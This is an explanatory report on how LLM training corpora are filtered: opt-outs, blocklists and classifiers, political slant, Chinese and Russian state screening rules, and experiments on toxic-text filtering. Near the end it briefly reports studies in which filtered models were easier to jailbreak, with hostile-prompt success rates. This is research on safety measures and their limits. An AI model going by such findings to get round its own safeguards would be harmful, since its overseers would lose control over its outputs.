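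Licensing can restore some of this text, because publishers that bar crawlers may sell AI companies access to their archives instead. But these deals favour publishers that are large enough to negotiate. An interviewee in Columbia Journalism Review worries that AI companies will overlook small outlets, such as a newspaper in Paducah, Kentucky, because the companies don't see what these outlets offer their communities.

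#### Who sets the opt-out

A supplier of web software, rather than the author, often makes the decision to opt out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Opt-outs were far rarer than among news sites, ranging from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, over 70% of opt-outs came from default settings, mostly those of one dominant platform for online shops. When a supplier switched the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of its customers' sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch it on themselves.

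So a single company's default can affect a national web more than thousands of individual decisions. The effect differs from that of the newspapers' opt-outs because the text is largely product pages. The Czech shops also mostly use a newer kind of signal, which allows crawling but carries a request not to train on the text. Common Crawl can still archive their pages, and whether they reach a model depends on whether the developer checks for the signal.

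Lawenda also shows that counting opt-outs from a list of the sites in Common Crawl's archive gives too low a total, because sites that bar CCBot are less likely to appear there. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's Slovak list with a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains and found that such lists miss about a third of the country's opt-outs.

#### Does the missing text matter?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of educational web pages, and removed every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the text. The share of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix otherwise barely changed. They then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge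 and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained with 1,158 news publishers also removed, averaged 42.6%.

Copying explains much of this. Before the *New York Times* site was removed, 0.354% of documents contained a run of 50 words that also appeared there, and afterwards 0.267% did. The removal eliminated only a quarter of the matching documents, because the rest were on other sites that had republished or quoted the newspaper. Facts first reported in a newspaper also appear in encyclopedias, blogs and rival papers.

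However, the model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and was more easily fooled by deliberately falsified claims. In a separate experiment, leaving out major medical publishers reduced medical knowledge. None of these tests measured political slant, and a model of this size learns too little for anyone to notice if an investigation into a town council was missing from its training data. The results suggest that opt-outs have so far had little effect on general skill, but they don't show how opt-outs affect knowledge that only one outlet had.

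### What filters remove

A filter identifies junk or abuse by some proxy, which may also catch certain people's writing. The classic case is C4, from which Google's researchers discarded every page containing any word from a list of about 400 obscene or sexual terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into clusters by content. Only 31% of the pages fell into mostly sexual clusters. Other clusters held medical, legal and political text.

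Among words that describe people, those for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal by the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues read samples of pages and judged 36% of those that mentioned gay people and 22% of those that mentioned lesbian people to be neither offensive nor sexual. They also used software to guess each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are rough, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

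Later corpora have mostly dropped the single-word rule. RefinedWeb's developers blocked web addresses instead, partly because of these findings, and the Olmo 3 team also blocked addresses. An address list can exclude a pornography site without removing a clinic's advice on sexual health, but someone still has to decide which sites to list. Many developers also run classifiers for toxic text as a safety measure, and these make errors too.

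Quality classifiers raise a subtler problem because they compare each page with examples of good writing that somebody chose. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter and ran it on about 900,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. School papers suit this test because the writers are of similar age and write in the same genre, and the school's location indicates something about their background. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not track whether a book had won literary acclaim or how factual a news source was, so a filter like this would not have made up for the loss of reliable newspapers.

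Developers still select text with classifiers trained on examples, but they have since changed the examples. Olmo 3's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles a helpful answer, which is also a preference for one kind of writing. Nobody seems to have repeated the school-newspaper test on this classifier, so it is unclear whether it still favours rich suburbs.

*AboutMe* (Li Lucy and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million pages on which website creators describe themselves, extracted their interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on the sites. Some of the quality classifiers acted as topic filters, keeping pages on certain subjects and discarding others regardless of how well they were written. The Olmo 3 team ranked each page only against others on the same topic, so that a whole topic would not be removed because its vocabulary scored poorly. Which pages are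 kept within each topic still depends on the classifier's biases.

Lucy and colleagues also found that language identifiers can fail to recognise English from some parts of the world. Most developers who want an English corpus, including the Olmo 3 team, still use such software, and it still makes mistakes. One example Common Crawl has published from its own work is an English reference to an article on how Nigeria's states got their names, which the software labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. Another is a French visitor's review of a holiday rental, which it labelled as Maltese. An error like the first removes a Nigerian page from an English corpus and wrongly adds it to a Dagbani one. When a language has few real pages, a small number of such errors can make up much of what a developer collects for it, so the tiny shares listed for such languages in Common Crawl's language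 table may be too high.

### The political content of open corpora

Few people can check the political balance of the corpora behind the leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the corpora behind three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (which was trained on RefinedWeb) and Pythia (which was trained on the older Pile). They randomly sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

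| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, second round | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Sample answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

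Well over nine tenths of the documents were classified as neutral, a category that includes both recipes and centrist editorials. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was largest in the post-training data, which developers select or write themselves, although these data contained less political text. The open web is therefore not the only source of a chatbot's political leanings.

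The ratios may be inaccurate. The instructions to the sorting models define left and right by the American parties, so a page in favour of renewable energy may count as left even where every party supports it. On a test set of expert-labelled American news articles, the models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which would make the true ratios higher. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news reports are, but neutral pages are so numerous that even a much lower error rate could account for much of the 6% that the models marked as political in Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues found a lean in the same direction when they classified articles by source, though their list for that check had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

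Even an exact ratio measures bias only against a target. A ratio of 1.8 is too high if the target is equal space for both sides, but nobody knows the right ratio if the target is to match what people publish in English.

The newest of the pretraining corpora has a lower ratio than RefinedWeb or the Pile. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that centrist and left-leaning publishers have been leaving the pool. But the corpora also differ in their filters and in the sources added by hand, so the lower ratio is only weak evidence that these departures changed the newest corpus.

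To see whether the text predicts the answers, Ceron and colleagues needed comparable scores for both. For the text, they had a language model decide whether each political document supported or opposed each of eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter immigration rules. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones, the score is

(S − O) / (S + O),

so 80 documents in favour and 20 against give 0.6. For the answers, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 ways, 30 times over, and averaged the answers on a similar scale from −1 to 1.

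The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus before any post-training, and this rose only to 0.96 after training on sample answers. This suggests that the general direction of a model's opinions is set by the end of pretraining. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, but so many of its answers were unusable that this could have been chance.

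But each correlation is based on only eight points, and the pretraining corpora correlate with one another (0.96 on average) even more closely than the models do with their own corpora. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably match Olmo 3's corpus about as well as its own. The figures are consistent with models getting their political leanings from text, but they are almost as consistent with something else the models share having produced the leanings of both the text and the models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the text and retraining the models.

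*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee et al., 2026) examines the political slant of C4 on 15 contested topics, using a language model to judge each text from the viewpoint of several invented personas. C4 leaned left overall, and strongly on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but its text on economic topics was fairly balanced. The paper also reports evidence that the slant carried over to models given further training.

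C4's blocklist removed an unusual number of pages that mention gay and lesbian people, according to Dodge and colleagues, yet the remaining text largely supported their rights. A corpus can therefore contain too little text about a group and still favour that group. Adding sympathetic editorials would not restore the missing health advice or personal stories, and counting left- and right-leaning documents would not reveal that they were missing.

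Such a count also does not show who wrote or selected the text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that training datasets for language models contained news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. A web-scale corpus can therefore include text approved by a government even if no developer decided to use it.

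## How do governments screen training data?

China has published step-by-step standards for how developers should check training text and which sources they should reject. Russia passed a law in 2026 under which the authorities will check finished models, and Russian officials are planning a national corpus. Some of these measures are legally binding, some are recommendations that companies can hardly ignore, and some exist only as officials' statements.

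### The legal force of China's standards

China's general regulation on generative AI is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). It requires companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues. They must also take steps against discrimination, including when they choose training data. The regulation exempts companies, universities and research institutes that build models without offering them to the public there.

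Two national standards turn these duties into tests. Both came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The agency's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers training data in more detail. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both, and the AI company DeepSeek helped draft the first.

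The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in a directory of AI rules, describes GB/T 45654 that way. In practice, companies have good reason to comply with the standard because, according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support the filing and registration of AI services. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Its forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, made the link to filing more explicit by requiring a company filing a service to assess it by the document's own methods and submit the report.

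It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply the standards. In a note to its translation of GB/T 45654, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the stricter measures are easy to enforce, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The official reason for screening is safety. The introduction to GB/T 45652 states that training data directly determine the quality and safety of a model's output, and that the risks in collecting and processing the data therefore need common rules. According to a note accompanying *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET's translation of the 2024 draft, "safety" includes physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering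 light.

### From source to training run

A developer who follows the two standards works through these steps:

1. **Assess the source.** Before collecting anything, the developer samples the source and estimates how much of its content includes "illegal and unhealthy" information. If the share is above 5%, the developer may not collect from that source. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier, a published dataset "or the like".
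2. **Collect.** The developer must respect the licences of published datasets and leave alone any page that robots.txt closes to crawlers. Bought data need a contract and assurances about their origin, quality and safety. Personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis.
3. **Check again.** The developer samples what has arrived from each source. If more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy, none of that source's text may go into training.
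4. **Filter.** Keyword lists, classifiers and human reviewers go through all the remaining data and remove the illegal and unhealthy items.
5. **Sample the result.** People check one sample of the filtered data and software checks another. Both samples have to reach a pass mark.
6. **Record origins.** Every document carries a label with its web address, or with the name of the dataset and the organisation that supplied it.

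The standards also describe how an assessor should test the work:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's records of source checks | 10% of records | No source above 5% collected or used |
| Filtered data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Filtered data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Labels of origin | 1,000 items for each type of source | All items labelled |
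| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

GB/T 45654 puts these methods in an appendix marked "for reference", but GB/T 45652 has the checks on data in its main text.

A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure the overall level of flagged material. The pass mark allows 160 bad items, and a corpus in which 5% of items were bad would pass well under 1% of the time. The software check is weaker than its size suggests, because a developer who tests the data with the same classifier that filtered them will miss the same items again and find almost nothing.

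The pass marks also allow a good deal of forbidden text. The web portion of Olmo 3's corpus has about 3 billion documents, and 2% of a corpus that size would be 60 million. Approval under these standards therefore does not guarantee that a model was trained without text on banned subjects.

### The listed risks

"Illegal and unhealthy" refers to a list in an appendix to GB/T 45654, which has 31 entries in five groups:

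| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Against core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
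| Unsuitable for sensitive services | 2 | Medical or financial content grossly at odds with science or "mainstream perception" |

The 5% limit applies only to the first 29 risks. The assessor uses the last two, which concern services such as medical advice and counselling, when calculating a pass rate.

Three entries are openly political. They cover inciting people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, harming national security, interests or image, and encouraging separatism or disturbing national unity and social stability. Two more, "false and harmful information" and anything else that laws or regulations prohibit, are open-ended enough to be used politically. Most of the other entries describe text that developers elsewhere also try to remove, such as leaked personal data.

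The political entries are broad because they define banned text by its effect on the state, even if the text is true. An accurate report on a mining disaster, for example, could harm the national image. The list does not exempt news reports, historians who quote a banned slogan, or officials who rebut one. The 2024 forerunner also separately banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The final standard's section on sources omits that ban, though the entry on legally prohibited content probably covers much of the same text.

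Developers screen for the risks on the list partly with keywords. The reference appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight entries on socialist values and 100 for each of the nine on discrimination. The minimums for individual entries total only 2,500, so developers choose most of the library with little guidance. The recommended minimum is 25 times the length of C4's blocklist, but the damage may not grow in proportion because GB/T 45652 also calls for classifiers and a library of ambiguous terms, which should keep some harmless pages from being removed.

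The appendix also recommends updating the keywords at least once a week, so a subject can become forbidden within days of an event. The model may already have learned about that subject from older text during pretraining, and the developer would then have to suppress that knowledge in post-training.

GB/T 45652 requires separate keyword lists and classifiers, and several sources, for each language in the corpus. Building these tools takes about as much work for a small language as for a large one but yields much less text. A developer might therefore reasonably leave out Tibetan or Uyghur, even though nobody has forbidden them.

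### A forum of a million posts

Suppose a Chinese forum has 1,000,000 posts and the developer's tools flag 60,000 of them (6%). The developer has to reject the whole forum and loses 940,000 permitted posts along with the flagged ones. If the tools had flagged only 50,000 (5%), the forum would have passed, and the filter would have removed those posts and kept the other 950,000.

The 5% rule shifts a corpus from sites where anyone can write towards sites with editors, even on subjects that the list does not mention. It excludes everything on the rejected forum, including harmless posts, so s(x) in the selection formula is zero even for a post about tomato seedlings. Gardening advice is easy to find elsewhere, but permitted talk about rents, school places or a careless local official is harder to replace, because people tend to post it on the same sites as prohibited remarks. Nearly all of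 a party newspaper stays in the corpus if hardly any of its text is flagged.

Errors in flagging make this worse. Let t be the true share of forbidden posts and f the share of harmless posts that the tools flag by mistake. If the tools catch every forbidden post, they will report a share of

t + (1 − t)f.

A forum where 2.5% of posts are forbidden is well within the limit. But if the screening tools catch all of those posts and also wrongly flag 3% of the permitted ones, they flag about 5.4% of the forum's posts (0.025 + 0.975 × 0.03), and the developer rejects the forum.

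Whether a source passes also depends partly on chance, because neither standard sets how many items a developer must sample. With a sample of 200 posts, the forum in the example passes if no more than ten are flagged, which would happen about a third of the time even though the true share of such posts is 6%. With 2,000 posts, it would pass about 3% of the time. A developer who wanted to use the forum could choose the smaller sample without breaking either standard.

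The outcome also depends on what counts as one source, which may matter as much as the 5% threshold. If the same million posts are part of a large published dataset in which only 2% of items are flagged, the whole dataset passes. The filter then removes 60,000 of the forum's posts and keeps 940,000. The phrase "or the like" leaves developers some freedom in defining a source.

Developers outside China also reject whole sites, as the Olmo 3 team did with spam and pornography. The Chinese rule differs because its grounds for rejection include politics and it applies to every developer who follows the standards. Outsiders can't tell how many sources the rule has eliminated, because neither standard requires developers to publish the sources they reject, and the records of origin describe only the text they accept.

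### Do the tests look for gaps?

The standards' clause on diversity is the closest they come to a check on what a corpus lacks. GB/T 45654 requires several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. GB/T 45652 requires at least two sources for each type, each supplying at least 1% of the data of that type. Text in one language counts as a type.

A corpus of Chinese text with 99% of its documents from one state news agency and 1% from another would meet both numerical requirements. The clause covers the number of suppliers but not their independence, so a corpus can comply even if all its suppliers share the same errors.

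The 1% minimum also limits each type of data to 100 sources, because shares add up to 100%. A developer who counted every domain in a Common Crawl archive as a source could never comply, so presumably developers count a whole crawl or dataset as one source. That makes the 5% rule less strict, for the reason the forum example shows, but it also allows two filtered versions of the same archive to count as two sources.

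Another clause requires developers who use foreign text to combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion within the same batch of training data. Neither standard defines "reasonable". CSET's translators note that "foreign" means anything from outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where publishers can print much that mainland sites can't. The clause sets no minimum for foreign text, so an assessor should pass a corpus that contains none but fail one with no domestic text.

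The random samples can't reveal gaps, because they show assessors only what the corpus contains. To find a gap, an assessor needs a list of subjects that ought to be there. Even then, searching a sample of 4,000 documents for those subjects would prove little. If one document in 10,000 in the corpus concerns a certain flood, there is still about a 67% chance (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰) that the sample includes none of them.

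GB/T 45654 tests the finished model with questions it should not refuse. The standard's reference appendix calls for a bank of at least 500 such questions, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and health. A model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions sampled from the bank. This discourages developers from making a chatbot avoid every sensitive subject, but it doesn't measure how complete the answers are. An answer that describes a province's history but omits a famine is not a refusal, and it contains none of the risks the standard lists.

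The rules on discrimination work the same way. They count insulting text about a group but not whether text by or about it is absent, so a corpus with nothing about disabled people could satisfy all nine entries. The other quality standards in the two documents, such as authenticity checks, also apply to the text a developer has. None of the tests on training data measures whether a subject, group or opinion is missing.

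### Rules for AI companions

Five Chinese authorities issued a separate regulation for chatbots that act as friends, partners or carers on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), its stated aims include healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of citizens' rights, and one reason for it was concern about users' emotional dependence. It doesn't cover customer service, office assistants, education or research tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

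The December 2025 draft regulated the content of training data more extensively than the final text does. GMT8 Press reported in *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) that the draft would have required datasets that fit core socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observed that the draft put the state's values into the data themselves rather than relying only on filtering a chatbot's answers.

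Article 11 of the final version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, cited here in a Japanese law firm's translation), drops the phrase about traditional culture but still requires training data to conform to core socialist values. The data must also come from lawful sources. Both rules apply to pretraining and later training. Providers must also increase the diversity of their data, but the article does not define this duty.

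The dropped phrase matters for what a corpus contains. A duty to embody traditional culture would have required developers to add certain text, or at least favour it, whereas they can meet a duty to conform to values by removing text. In both versions, the state's values limit the kinds of diversity a developer can pursue.

Unlike the two standards, this regulation is binding. A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet authority when it launches a service, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider handled its training data. Authorities can order a provider to correct violations. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health was harmed. For a large company, losing the service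 is a greater threat than these fines.

The article could also affect ordinary chatbots, because companies usually build several products on one base model. A company that wants to offer a companion may find it cheaper to screen the shared model's pretraining corpus than to train a separate model. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that providers of companions must also still follow the 2023 regulation's rules on training data.

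### The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus

China also supplies training text. The 2023 regulation promotes public platforms for training data, according to the English version from CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law. One result is the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, whose version 4.0 came out on 15 September 2026. ITHome's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) reports that the Cyber Security Association of China and the national internet emergency centre made it with companies including Baidu, iFlytek (speech technology) and Zhihu (a question-and-answer site), under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Developers can get it after registering and verifying their identity.

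The association presents the corpus as a way to increase the supply of high-quality Chinese text and give developers data they can trust. That is a reasonable aim, since Common Crawl has relatively little Chinese text. The announcement gives the total size, 120 GB, but no breakdown by source, so outsiders can't tell from it how much comes from state media and how much from users of sites such as Zhihu.

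At 120 GB, the corpus is too small to replace web text. If it is all plain text at three bytes per Chinese character, it has about 40 billion characters. At one to two characters per token, that is 20 to 40 billion tokens, or 0.3–0.7% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main pretraining. Repeating it 20 times, the most that the Apple experiments supported for scarce text in a large mixture, would yield at most 800 billion tokens, so most of the training text would still have to come from other sources.

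A small corpus can still influence a model if developers use it late in training. The Basic Corpus would fit into a short second round of pretraining like Olmo 3's. Developers who train largely on foreign text could also use it to show that they have added a share of domestic text. But its use is optional, and adding it doesn't remove anything from the rest of a developer's data.

### Russia's law on foundation models

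Russia's AI law regulates models and contains little about the text used to train them. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July 2026, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the president signed it and that it appeared on the official portal on 26 July. The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters.

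The law creates two kinds of official status. A *sovereign* model must come from a developer under Russian control who carries out and can reproduce every stage of its development, including the training. A *national* model also needs a developer under Russian control, but can use foreign parts that have an open-source licence. Both must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Both must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains. These provisions take effect on 1 March 2027.

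Developers have reason to want a status because the government can restrict sensitive uses, such as state information systems, to models that have one. Existing systems have until 1 September 2032 to adapt, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers of models with a status can also train on copyrighted works without infringement, provided they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible without technical barriers. This exception widens the range of text available for training, whereas China's standards narrow it.

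According to the official explanatory note, the law's aims are faster development, technological independence, public safety and more efficient government. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields. A state that runs its tax or health systems on a model understandably wants to know who controls it. That interest explains the rules on ownership and data centres better than the test of moral values.

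An earlier draft would have required sovereign and national models to train only on data of Russian origin, according to *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (Antipov, 2026). The oil company Rosneft, the phone company MegaFon, the online shop Wildberries and others objected that the draft's restrictions would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. They also argued that all Russian models rely on foreign components and open datasets, and that there isn't enough freely available text in Russian. The cost and time estimates come from companies with an interest in the outcome. The government dropped the requirement.

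A model can therefore be officially national while most of its knowledge comes from a corpus that no Russian authority has seen. Denuo notes that Russian businesses often build on open models such as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, both helped draft GB/T 45654. A Russian model built on either one may therefore inherit gaps created by Chinese screening, as well as biases from the web text its Chinese developer used. Further training on Russian text can add knowledge, but the Russian developer may never learn what the original corpus left out.

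How the check on values will work is still undecided. Tatyana Matveyeva, who heads the presidential directorate for communications technology, said on 9 October 2026 that officials were drafting the by-laws, including those on cultural and spiritual values, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). If inspectors only question the finished model, a developer could probably pass by adjusting the model in post-training, without changing the corpus. If they also ask about training data, developers will have a reason to screen it in advance, perhaps more strictly than the inspectors would.

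### Russia's planned national corpus

Another presidential official has described a plan that goes beyond the law. On 24 September 2026 Alexander Zhuravsky, deputy head of the directorate for public projects, told a cultural forum in St Petersburg that President Putin had ordered the creation of a national data corpus. Prime's *В России появится база данных для обучения нейросетей* (2026) reports that Zhuravsky's office is working on it with the Academy of Sciences, universities and the largest AI companies. He wants models to know Russia's "civilisational cultural code" and be oriented towards Russian values.

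Zhuravsky said Western models officially distributed in Russia should also train on the corpus and have a "rating of desirable and correct answers" for use in the country. The law, as Pepeliaev Group and Denuo describe it, requires neither, and its drafters removed an earlier ban on cross-border AI services.

Zhuravsky gave several reasons, including that AI can manipulate people and falsify information, and that users may not realise their data can serve other people's interests. He was especially worried about children who grow up with Western assistants. Citing Russia's Higher School of Economics, he said that 14% of pupils in the sixth and seventh grades believe AI never makes mistakes, compared with 5% in the tenth and eleventh. He extrapolated that about half of first-graders probably accept AI uncritically, although the survey had not included them.

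The survey figures support teaching children to doubt what a chatbot tells them. They are weaker support for a state corpus, because a child who never questions a Western model would not question a Russian one either, and would pick up any bias in the approved text just as easily.

Zhuravsky's plan combines a training corpus with a rating of answers. The corpus would change what a model reads in pretraining or continued pretraining, while the ratings resemble the pairs of better and worse replies that developers use in post-training. A Western company could meet both demands by training its existing model further for the Russian market. Unlike China's 5% rule, this would remove nothing from the original corpus. It would give the approved text more weight and make the approved answers more likely, but the model could still have learned a good deal from text that the Russian authorities would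 never have chosen.

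## Which harms does vetting reduce, and at what cost?

The clearest test of vetting is to compare two models trained on corpora that differ only in whether they include the suspect text. Because this is expensive, researchers have mostly done it with small models, and they have tested their own filters rather than a government's rules. The results differ sharply between harms. Filtering is good at keeping specialised knowledge out of a model, but it is less effective at making a model polite and can make it worse at recognising abuse.

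### Toxic text

Researchers call text toxic if it is abusive, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues reported the first systematic test of vetting in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of C4 and the Pile.

For the toxicity tests they scored documents with Perspective, a Google classifier that learned from forum comments rated by people. Scores run from 0 to 1. They removed every document above a cut-off, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with lower cut-offs:

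| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7 |

The models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output when given provocative prompts. They were also the worst at detecting toxic text, even though every model got extra training on detection before the test. The model trained on a corpus with the least toxic documents removed was the best at detection.

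The filter hurt the answers even though the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse because they had less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the mildest 8% of documents improved the scores while removing the most toxic 5% lowered them. Toxic documents were also better written on average, largely because books combine careful prose with swearing and sex. Removing books from the Pile cut toxic output by 6.2% and toxicity detection by 1.3%, while removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%.

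The experiment used Perspective both to select the documents to remove and to evaluate the models' output. It therefore shows that filtered models produce less of what Perspective scores as toxic, which may differ from what a reader would find abusive.

#### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) avoided the problem of shrinking corpora by adding text. They kept the same C4 text and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained two copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic.

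One of these was steering. It finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxic text, and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a test whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 plus 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
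| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan in its training data was initially more toxic than the other model but less toxic after every treatment. The figure of 2.6 overstates its advantage, because strong steering also damaged its ordinary writing more than the other model's. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison because it left the two models about equally good at predicting normal text (losses of 2.65 and 2.63, where lower is better). With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data was less than half as toxic as the other.

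Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. If each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j.

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. When two directions overlap, pushing the model away from one also moves it along the other. In a toy model that represented 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern was heavily entangled, but became less so as its share of the data grew. A model that has seen little abuse may likewise store it in a direction that it also uses for something innocent, so the developer can't push the model away from abuse without affecting the innocent use too.

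The benefit for steering peaked at 10% 4chan text and shrank above that, and the paper warns developers not to copy that number. It is also unclear whether the 4chan text made the model harder to attack. With strong steering, hostile prompts succeeded against it 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model, but with 200 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

Larger efforts have run into the same difficulty. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using language models, which judge context better than a word list can, to score a corpus on five levels of risk. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from that project and from the Harvard one were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered models, even after safety training.

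A developer can run any of these filters without official approval. A public authority could require all developers to use the same cut-off, but the experiments give little reason to do so. A chatbot for children and a tool that helps moderators find threats need different amounts of toxic text in their training data, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that no single filter suits every purpose.

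### Dangerous technical knowledge

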